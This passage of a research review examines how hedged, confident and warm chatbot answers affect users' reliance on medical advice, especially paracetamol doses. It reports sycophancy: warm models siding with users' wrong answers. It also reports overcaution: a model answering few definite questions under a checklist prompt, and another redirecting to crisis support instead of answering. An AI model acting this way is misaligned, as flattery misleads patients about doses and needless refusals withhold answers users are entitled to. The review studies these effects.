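Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, seem to contradict this result. They showed 115 people, mostly from Germany, the UK and Switzerland, 15 short exchanges with a chatbot about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's fever. Eight replies were worded confidently and seven tentatively. Participants rated how confident each reply sounded and whether they would follow it, on scales from 1 to 7.

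The paper reports the ratings for each scenario. Averaging them by wording and accuracy gives the following results:

| Advice | Wording | Scenarios | Sounds confident | Would follow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Confident | 5 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Right | Tentative | 5 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Wrong | Confident | 3 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Wrong | Tentative | 2 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Participants thought tentative replies sounded about as confident as confident ones, and they were no less willing to follow them. When the advice was wrong, they were more willing to follow the tentative replies. But the scenarios differed in much more than tone. One of the confident wrong replies told a user with heartburn to ignore it because "Heartburn is never dangerous". One of the tentative ones said a headache with disturbed vision was "probably just eye strain or dehydration". The headache claim is easier to believe whatever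 its tone, and 36% of participants thought it was accurate, compared with 11% for the heartburn claim.

A fair test of tone would show the same advice in both wordings to different people, as Kim and colleagues did. Denecke and Gabarron used scenarios written by an AI tool, which didn't repeat the same advice in both wordings. Everyone also saw the scenarios in the same order, so practice or fatigue could have affected the later ratings. Their significance tests don't test the effect of tone, because they compare how confident a reply sounded with how willing people were to follow that same reply.

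The survey also recorded what people said they would do, and saying they would follow a reply had no consequences for them. In the experiment with Copilot's answers, participants had to commit to an answer and could look for a better one first. The survey is therefore weak evidence that hedges have no effect, and the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

"Probably" is a much weaker signal of doubt than "I'm not sure, but", and the wording of a hedge can affect how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers to trivia questions that opened with different phrases. They relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 16% with "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", and 84% with either "It's most likely" or "I am sure it's". The percentages are all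 multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements for each phrase, so small differences mean little. The large differences suggest that when a user should check a dose, the assistant should express its doubt plainly.

### Hedging every answer or only the doubtful ones

Kim and colleagues assigned hedges at random, so their experiment can't show what a well-placed hedge would do. An invented example shows how much placement matters. An assistant answers 100 questions about doses and gets 90 right. Users follow 90% of its plain answers and 70% of its hedged ones, whether the answers are right or wrong.

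| What the assistant hedges | Wrong doses followed | Right doses followed | Wrong doses prevented | Right doses lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 81 | – | – |
| All 100 answers | 7 | 63 | 2 | 18 |
| 8 of the 10 wrong and 10 of the 90 right | 7.4 | 79 | 1.6 | 2 |

With selective hedging, users follow 70% of the eight hedged wrong answers and 90% of the two unhedged ones, for a total of 7.4 wrong answers followed (5.6 + 1.8). This prevents most of the wrong doses that hedging every answer would prevent, but only a ninth as many right ones. Hedging the remaining 82 answers would prevent only 0.4 more wrong doses, along with 16 more right ones.

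Hedging every answer stops users from following nine right doses for each wrong one, so it is worthwhile only if following a wrong dose is more than nine times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That may be true of a drug with a narrow margin between an effective and a dangerous dose. A stronger hedge wouldn't improve the ratio: if users followed only 50% of the hedged answers, hedging every answer would stop them from following 4 wrong doses and 36 right ones. The checklist prompt that stopped GPT-5.4-mini from approving prohibited doses had a similar drawback, since the model then answered few questions that had a definite answer.

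The example counts every rejected right answer as a loss, which overstates the loss for users who check. Someone who doubts a correct dose and reads the packet takes the same dose a minute later. People who guess, skip the dose, or no longer have the packet do lose out.

It also assumes that hedges deter people equally from right and wrong answers. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, where people could search, hedges deterred people more from wrong answers. If the differences they found within each group held, first-person hedges on all 100 answers would prevent about 0.8 wrong choices and lose 2.7 right ones, while impersonal hedges would prevent 1.5 and lose 10.5. These ratios are better than nine to one, but hedging every answer would still lose more right choices than the number of wrong ones it prevented. This calculation assumes that people would treat an accurate assistant as they treated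 one that was wrong half the time.

To hedge selectively, an assistant needs some idea of which of its answers are wrong. An assistant that hedges 8 of its 10 wrong answers and only 10 of its 90 right ones has an AUROC of 0.84, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In Bentegeac and colleagues' test on medical exam questions, the best-performing answer probabilities reached that level, but stated confidence didn't. Models left to hedge on their own also leave many wrong answers unhedged. In Mo and colleagues' test, at least 66% of the replies that accepted an invented drug as real expressed no doubt.

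### Well-placed and badly placed hedges in a puzzle

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, compared well-placed hedges with badly placed ones. They showed 210 people recorded conversations in which a person describes a puzzle piece and GPT-4.1 chooses a matching one from a set. The participants decided whether to accept each choice, and most couldn't see the piece. The model had chosen correctly in only 36% of cases.

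| Message from the model | Right choices accepted (%) | Wrong choices accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0 | 78.3 |
| Original message and a description of the chosen piece | 78.6 | 57.1 |
| Description, with hedges on about half of the wrong choices | 73.7 | 36.4 |
| Description, with hedges wherever the model was uncertain | 60.1 | 50.2 |

In the third row, the researchers used the correct answers to place the hedges, which no real assistant could do. Acceptance of wrong choices fell by 21 percentage points compared with the description alone, and acceptance of right choices by 5. In the fourth row, the same hedges appeared wherever the model's uncertainty exceeded a threshold. They lowered acceptance of wrong choices by only 7 points and of right choices by 18. On these turns, the model's uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.5, so the hedges were no better placed than random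 ones.

Users accepted right choices somewhat less often even in the third row, where none of those choices had a hedge. The first-person group in the medical experiment was also warier of unhedged answers. Poelitz and colleagues summarise that experiment as showing that hedges reduced acceptance without improving accuracy. Their summary fits the comparison of hedged with unhedged answers within a group, but the first-person group as a whole was clearly more accurate than the group that saw plain answers.

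Describing the piece helped almost as much as the well-placed hedges and did no harm when the choice was right. It worked without knowing which choices were wrong, because people could compare the described piece with the one the speaker had asked for. The equivalent for a dose might be to state what the answer assumes, such as "for an adult over 50 kg who takes 500 mg tablets and no other product with paracetamol". A reader who weighs 45 kg could then see that the answer doesn't fit. Nobody appears to have tested this with doses, and a puzzle in which most choices are wrong is very different from a conversation about medicine.

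### Disclaimers and longer warnings

A disclaimer that appears with every answer has the same weakness as hedging everything. It is less clear whether people react to disclaimers at all. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, seven of the 15 replies had a disclaimer, such as a statement that the advice doesn't replace a professional opinion. The share of people who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% for replies with a disclaimer and from 41% to 88% for those without.

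The 41% figure is probably a mistake. The paper also reports that, for replies without a disclaimer, at most 20.9% of people were neutral about a second opinion and at most 15.7% were against it, so at least 63% must have been in favour each time.

Even with correct figures, the comparison would be weak evidence about the effect of disclaimers. Only one of the seven replies with a disclaimer gave wrong advice, compared with four of the eight without. People who notice bad advice want a second opinion anyway, which could hide any effect of the disclaimers. Among replies with a disclaimer, the share of people who wanted a second opinion ranged from 50% for sound advice about a rash to 89% for false reassurance about heartburn, which fits this explanation. The wording also varied, so Denecke and Gabarron treat the results as exploratory.

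Zhou and colleagues tested whether longer warnings work better than a single line. Their 500 US participants each read five sample chatbot conversations on subjects such as diabetes, arthritis and loneliness. For 116 participants, the only warning was the usual line "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of the screen. The other 384 first went through a series of cards that each named a risk, showed a conversation in which it occurred and explained what was wrong with the reply.

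The cards lowered average trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a little less than half a standard deviation (d = −0.45). Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about the general risks of language models. Adding an explanation of how the models work had no clear further effect.

The cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could be due to chance. In written comments, many participants concluded that they should be careful and verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how. A warning about a dose could easily include both, with an instruction to compare the single dose, the interval and the daily limit with those on the packet.

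Among people who saw only the standard disclaimer, those who knew least about language models trusted them most and were the most confident about when to use them. The cards reduced these differences. Only people who knew more about language models became more confident, while those who dislike analytical thinking lost the most confidence. Some of that lost confidence may have been unjustified, but the experiment didn't measure whether people made better decisions about when to rely on a chatbot.

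The warning cards shifted people's preferences away from chatbots and towards ordinary web search for medical questions and for help in living with a condition, but not for companionship. This suggests that people who ask about a dose are more likely to listen to a warning than those who want someone to talk to. But participants saw each card for at least five seconds and were asked to rate its importance. Users of a real app would probably give a warning much less attention, especially after the first few times.

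### Marking the uncertain part of an answer

A reply about paracetamol can contain a single dose, an interval and a daily limit, and the assistant may have good reason to doubt only one of them. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether it helps to show users which parts of an answer are uncertain. Like Kim and colleagues, they used eight hard medical questions, with four answered correctly and four incorrectly, in this case by GPT-4o-mini. The 192 participants all had a degree but did not work in medicine, and they could follow links or search the web.

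One group saw no indication of uncertainty. A second saw a bar with one score for the whole answer, and a third saw a diagram with a score for the main claim and for each argument for or against it. The fourth saw uncertain words highlighted in red, with darker shades for more uncertainty. The table gives the results in percentages.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the model | Correct answers | Clicked a link | Searched the web |
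|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4 | 65.7 | 55.7 | 34.2 |
| The whole answer | 65.7 | 61.7 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Each argument | 66.9 | 64.6 | 31.8 | 24.7 |
| Each word | 73.0 | 64.8 | no clear change | no clear change |

None of the three displays made people more accurate. Marking individual words made people agree with the model about six percentage points more often, whether the model was right or wrong. The diagram of arguments reduced checking, possibly because people felt they had already seen everything they needed. One participant in that group said they did not verify because the AI had already summarised the key information.

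The scores may be the cause. Models are often overconfident, and the researchers didn't select for accurate scores, since they wanted to reproduce what current methods give users. A display that marks few words in a wrong answer as uncertain suggests that the rest are reliable. This could easily happen with a dose, since a model can give a wrong final figure a probability close to 100%.

Villavicencio and colleagues also measured uncertainty differently for each display. The colours came from the model's word probabilities, while the other two displays used the model's ratings of its own uncertainty. The experiment compares three complete designs, so it can't separate the effect of finer detail from that of the measurement or the picture. The result is still a warning to developers, because they would have to make the same choices.

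Suggesting how people can respond to an uncertain passage may work better than only marking it. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that picks out the doubtful parts of a long answer, ranks them, explains why each is doubtful and suggests how to respond. In a test, 18 people with limited time to verify a text checked it more efficiently and directed their effort better with the tool than with confidence marks alone. The test was small and not about medicine.

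In a preparatory study, Mei and colleagues asked 12 people to highlight anything uncertain in AI-written biographies and in explanations of events and scientific ideas. Very specific details often made these readers suspicious, whereas people in price-guessing experiments preferred advisers who gave exact figures. The difference may come from the task, since people told to look for errors know that precise details are easy to get wrong. The readers also found errors mainly in subjects they already knew something about. Without that knowledge, they tended to doubt a whole passage. A user who doubted a whole medical answer in this way wouldn't know which of three numbers in it to look up.

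### Whether a model's confidence becomes the user's

An assistant's confidence can also change how sure people are of their own judgement. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people guessed from details such as age, education and occupation whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They made 40 guesses alone, then 40 with an AI model, then 40 alone again, and stated their confidence each time. The model was right 80% of the time, and its average confidence was about 80%.

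People's average confidence in their own guesses moved closer to the model's while they worked with it. They stated their confidence on each question before they saw the model's guess, so the shift must have come from what they had seen on earlier questions. Some of the shift remained after they stopped working with the model. Their accuracy stayed at about 64% throughout, so anyone whose confidence rose to the model's 80% had become overconfident.

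The effect weakened when people learned after every guess whether they had been right, and their confidence in the last stage no longer differed reliably from their confidence in the first. Users of medical AI assistants rarely get such feedback. Someone who takes slightly too much paracetamol usually notices nothing, and may see that as proof that the dose was fine.

Li and colleagues had no group that worked without the model throughout, so some of the change may have come from practice or from getting used to the scale. The medical experiments offer limited support for doubt carrying over to users too. In Kim and colleagues' study, people were less confident in their own final answers when the assistant had hedged. In Villavicencio and colleagues' study, people who saw a score for the whole answer or for each argument were less confident in their own answers than people who saw none, but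 no more accurate. If the effect extends to doses, a user of a confident assistant might feel surer about the next dose even without asking the assistant about it.

Confidence is least useful when the user and the model disagree. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams, each with two AI partners. On some questions, the players agreed on an answer, saw both partners' answers with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave a final answer. When the players and a partner disagreed, going by the partner's confidence was little better than tossing a coin. In one case, a partner gave the wrong answer with 93% confidence, while another gave the right answer with 87%.

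The teams did better with the partners than without them, and they rarely abandoned a right answer because of a wrong suggestion. Their more common error was keeping a wrong answer when a partner had the right one. They did this especially often, 64.5% of the time, when the other partner agreed with their mistake. Explanations that pointed to specific clues in the question made the teams more willing to give up a wrong answer.

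This was a tournament, not a controlled experiment, and quiz experts can draw on more knowledge of their own than most people who ask about a drug. But patients could easily put themselves in the situation Gor and colleagues describe. Someone who believes three hours between doses is enough, and gets "three" from one assistant and "four" from another, may well go with the one that agrees. An answer that quotes the interval from the packet would give that person something to check, whereas "90% sure" would not.

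## What a friendly tone does to accuracy and to persuasion

Assistants often surround a number with friendly words, such as sympathy for a headache or praise for asking. Making a model friendlier may change what it tells people, for example by leading it to agree with a wrong dose. Benchmarks can test for this. Even when the content stays the same, the tone may make people more or less willing to act on it, and testing that requires experiments with people.

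### One dose in two tones

For the person who took two paracetamol tablets at noon and asks at three about another dose, a plain answer under the British rule might read:

> Wait until four o'clock. You can take one or two tablets at a time, at least four hours apart, and no more than eight in 24 hours.

A warm answer with the same content might read:

> I'm so sorry your head still hurts, and it's great that you checked first! You'll need to wait until four o'clock. You can take one or two tablets at a time, at least four hours apart, and no more than eight in 24 hours. I really hope you feel better soon.

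The warm version gives the same instructions but adds sympathy, praise and a good wish, which are enough to make a text seem caring. In an Australian survey, *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026), people judged the empathy of two health summaries mainly by tone and wording, not clinical content.

Other friendly phrases do change the advice. "Don't worry" plays down the risk, and "you know your body best" implies that the reader can ignore the limit. Warm answers in real use often differ in content too. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* compared ChatGPT's answers with physicians' answers on an online forum and found that ChatGPT's contained more reassurance and praise, but also more biomedical information and more encouragement to follow up. If people prefer such answers, it may be for their content rather than their tone.

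The warm answer about paracetamol is also almost twice as long as the plain answer, so a fair test would add neutral words to the plain one to rule out an effect of length.

### Five models trained to be warmer

The best-known evidence that warmth changes content comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The researchers told GPT-4o to rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o and four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters.

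On medical exam questions, the warm models' error rate was 8.6 percentage points higher than the original models'. This was the largest increase on the four tests, which also covered trivia, common misconceptions and disinformation. The average increase was 7.4 points. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the average increase was below 10 points on all four tests.

In the harder conditions, the gap between warm and original models was closer to the abstract's range. It grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, and 12.1 points when the user suggested a wrong answer and also expressed an emotion. Someone who writes "I feel awful, and I think three hours between doses is long enough" does both, although the researchers didn't test questions about doses. In a summary of the study, the Oxford Internet Institute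 (2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response".

Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks to find out whether warmth was the cause:

- The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, except for the smallest model on the knowledge test. The training had therefore not damaged them across the board.
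- Warm replies were shorter on average, but after adjusting for length, the increase in errors was still 7.0 points.
- Three of the models also went through "cold" training, on the same conversations rewritten in a direct, emotionally neutral style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points above those of the original models to 13 points below.
- Asking for warmth in the prompt, without any training, had similar effects, but they were smaller and less consistent.

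The cold training is the most important check because it used the same conversations. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), included it for only two models. The published version added GPT-4o, and the share of comparisons in which the cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm ones fell from around 90% to 79%. The medical result didn't change, but the new title uses the more cautious wording that warmth "can reduce" accuracy.

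### The same conversations without the warmth

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the conversations used for training may have caused much of the drop in accuracy. Long chats with ChatGPT have little in common with short factual questions, so a model trained on them may get worse at answering such questions whatever the tone. To test this, they trained models on the original replies as well as on warm rewrites. A third version matched the tone to the question, for example professional for medicine and warm for personal problems.

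They used 15,870 conversations from the same public collection and three models with about 8 billion parameters each. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two medical tests, MedQA (exam questions) and Medical-o1 (medical reasoning).

| Test | Model | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies | Matched tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Llama-3.1-8B | 59 | 57 | 56 | 61 |
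| Exam questions | Qwen3-8B | 66 | 63 | 62 | 61 |
| Exam questions | DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 68 | 58 | 59 | 58 |
| Medical reasoning | Llama-3.1-8B | 43 | 42 | 41 | 43 |
| Medical reasoning | Qwen3-8B | 49 | 37 | 35 | 39 |
| Medical reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 47 | 37 | 37 | 36 |

Training on the original replies lowered the average score by 5.0 points on the exam questions and 7.7 points on medical reasoning. Training on warm replies lowered it by 5.3 and 8.7 points. Warmth therefore added at most one point to the average loss, which is too small to mean much. The paper gives two exam scores for the same untrained Llama model, 59% and 55%, which differ by more than that.

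In this experiment, the conversations explain nearly all of the loss in medical accuracy. They less clearly explain the loss in the earlier experiment. If the conversations alone had caused that loss, the cold models should have lost accuracy too, and they mostly didn't. Shi and colleagues used smaller models and almost ten times as many conversations, which may account for the difference. Alternatively, rewriting the replies in a direct style may have made them better training material than the originals. Training the same models on original, warm and cold replies could settle the question.

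The reply also does little to challenge the finding about users' false beliefs. Shi and colleagues measured sycophancy with opinion questions about politics, philosophy and language research, which have no agreed right answer. The untrained models already sided with the user about 94% to 96% of the time, so warmth could raise that rate only slightly. Ibrahim and colleagues used questions with known answers, so their result is more relevant to a user who suggests a wrong dose and asks the assistant to confirm it.

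### Asking for warmth in the prompt

A company can also make an assistant friendlier by adding instructions to its prompt. This involves no training, so the training data can't cause any change. Shi and colleagues tested two models with prompts of increasing warmth, including one that Ibrahim and colleagues had used, which tells the model to write like the user's closest friend. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

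| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B, exam | Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | GPT-4o-mini, exam | GPT-4o-mini, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.0 | 43.4 | 75.6 | 60.9 |
| Slightly friendly | 56.0 | 43.9 | 76.2 | 61.1 |
| Warm and supportive | 53.0 | 39.6 | 75.2 | 63.6 |
| Emotional connection first | 51.6 | 33.7 | 74.4 | 62.1 |
| Closest friend | 42.6 | 21.7 | 73.2 | 63.3 |
| Accuracy first, warmth second | 58.6 | 46.7 | 76.6 | 61.4 |

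The closest-friend prompt halved Llama's medical reasoning score, from 0.434 to 0.217. GPT-4o-mini's score on the same test rose slightly, and its exam score fell by only 2.4 points. Warm instructions can therefore make a small model's medical answers much worse without retraining, which doesn't quite fit the paper's title.

Tone may be only part of the explanation. The closest-friend prompt is long and detailed, and it raised Llama's score in school mathematics from 39% to 65%, so it must have changed more than the model's tone. Still, Llama's medical scores fell with each step beyond slight friendliness. The prompt that put accuracy first and warmth second did at least as well as the plain one on both tests with both models, so a developer doesn't have to give up all friendliness.

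Matching the tone to the task was less successful. Shi and colleagues built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples in two versions, one warm throughout and one professional on medical questions. On the exam questions, all three models scored 2 to 4 points lower with the professional tone than with the warm one. On medical reasoning, one model scored a point lower and the other two scored 2 points higher. The matched tone made the models somewhat less likely to side with users' opinions but didn't make their medical answers more accurate.

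Both versions avoided most of the losses from the ShareGPT chats, the public collection used in the first experiment. But the smaller set included 1,000 medical examples from the training questions of the same two tests, so good results on those tests are unsurprising.

The user's tone can also affect accuracy. The researchers added a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after each question, and medical reasoning scores fell in five of the six model versions they tested. The untrained Llama model's score dropped from 43% to 29%, in part because it sometimes pointed the user to crisis support instead of answering. After training on the smaller set, it lost only about 4 points. People who ask about painkillers are often in pain and may mention it, but benchmark questions rarely include such remarks.

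None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-4o-mini's steadier results suggest that more capable models may be less affected by a request for warmth, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

### A friendly assistant that argues against experts

To measure how tone affects people, researchers have to keep the content the same. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) nearly did this in *Personalized to Persuade*, using a story about a fictional city that needs flood barriers. The 407 British participants read that experts recommended setting aside money for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. They decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. Then they talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions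 again.

The assistant used the same counterarguments with everyone. In the warm version, it praised the question and added emojis. In the versions with personal framing, it explained its arguments through the participant's job, studies or hobbies.

| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts (points) | Switched from approving to rejecting the budget (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11.5 | 60.3 |
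| Neutral, personal framing | 4.4 | 54.2 |
| Warm | 4.0 | 57.5 |
| Warm, personal framing | 8.2 | 56.4 |

The percentages in the last column refer to people who had approved the budget at first.

The neutral assistant without personal framing lowered confidence in the experts the most. Adding warmth weakened its effect by 7.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 14.3), after adjusting for differences between participants. When the assistant used personal framing, warmth made no reliable difference. Averaged across assistants with and without personal framing, the effect of warmth was only 1.9 points and could be due to chance, so the results don't show that friendliness generally makes an assistant less persuasive.

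Yazan and colleagues suggest that the neutral assistant may have seemed more competent, or that the praise may have looked like an attempt to persuade, but they tested neither idea. The contrast in warmth was also modest, since participants rated even the neutral assistants fairly warm, at 4.5 out of 7, compared with 5.4 for the warm ones.

Tone and framing had no detectable effect on decisions, but each percentage in the last column is based on only about 70 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten points. The overall shift toward rejecting the budget was clearer. After the conversation, 57% of those who had approved the budget rejected it, while only 9.5% of those who had rejected it approved it. Some people might have changed their minds just because they had to decide twice, and the experiment had no group without an assistant for comparison.

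The experiment partly resembles a question about a dose. Participants knew little about the subject, and an assistant contradicted a more expert source, as it would if it gave a higher daily limit than the packet. The results suggest that an assistant can persuade people to believe it over such a source without being friendly.

But the flood budget had no correct answer, and the choice had no consequences for the participants. An assistant usually gives a dose as a bare number, without a series of arguments, and the reader can check it against the packet. Someone in pain may also want permission to take another tablet, and sympathy could affect that person in a way that an emoji in a budget discussion does not.

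### Agreement with a friendly wrong answer

An experiment with factual questions suggests the opposite. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six difficult general-knowledge questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time, and participants could use any other source, including the web. The warm answers were the neutral ones rewritten to open with "Amazing question!" and end with an offer to explore the topic further.

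People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. The researchers think warmth sways people mainly when they are uncertain, as many people who ask about a dose would be. This experiment also resembles a dosing question more than the flood story does, because each question had a right answer that people could look up. But the questions weren't medical, and a wrong answer cost participants only a ten-pence bonus.

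Web search didn't remove the problem. Whether people checked an answer depended mostly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots. Some checked every time and others never did. A company that relies on users to check the doses a friendly assistant gives would therefore mainly protect people who already check everything.

### Empathy and the intention to follow health advice

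Few experiments appear to vary a health chatbot's warmth and measure whether people intend to follow its advice, and their results conflict. In *The Effects of Expressing Empathy/Autonomy Support Using a COVID-19 Vaccination Chatbot* (Trzebiński, Claessens and colleagues, 2023), 196 unvaccinated adults in Belgium asked a chatbot their own questions about COVID-19 vaccines. For about half of them, many of the answers included phrases such as "I understand your concern" or a reminder that the choice was theirs. The others got the same answers without these additions.

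The empathetic phrases didn't improve people's opinion of the chatbot. On a five-point scale, willingness to use or recommend it averaged 3.15 with the phrases and 3.45 without, a difference that could be due to chance. When the chatbot often replied that it didn't understand the question, the phrases made people feel less free to make their own choice. That feeling may in turn have slightly weakened their intention to get vaccinated, but the evidence for this effect is marginal.

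Only 44 of the 196 people ever saw the chatbot fail to understand them, so this pattern is based on a small group. The chatbot chose from 181 prepared answers, which made it far more limited than a current assistant. A similar problem could still arise if an assistant answers a question about a dose with sympathy and a suggestion to see a doctor, but no number.

*The doctor's digital double* reports the opposite effect, that warmth promoted the intention to follow the doctor's advice. Students at a US university played the patient in a simulated video consultation with a doctor, who was either a real actor or a computer animation. The researchers varied the doctor's warmth through words, voice, facial expressions and movements. The result may apply better to talking avatars than to text chat, because a caring face and voice may persuade people in a way that sympathetic text does not.

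People also disagree about whether an AI should sound warm. Some respondents in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) trusted AI answers more because of their objective tone, while others trusted them less because they lacked empathy. In *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, a survey of people caring for children, warmth affected satisfaction overall, but 18 caregivers rejected empathetic language from an AI entirely because they saw it as performative or manipulative, and they found the chatbot less credible for using it. An experiment that finds no average effect of warmth may therefore include some people who trust a warm AI more and others who trust it less.
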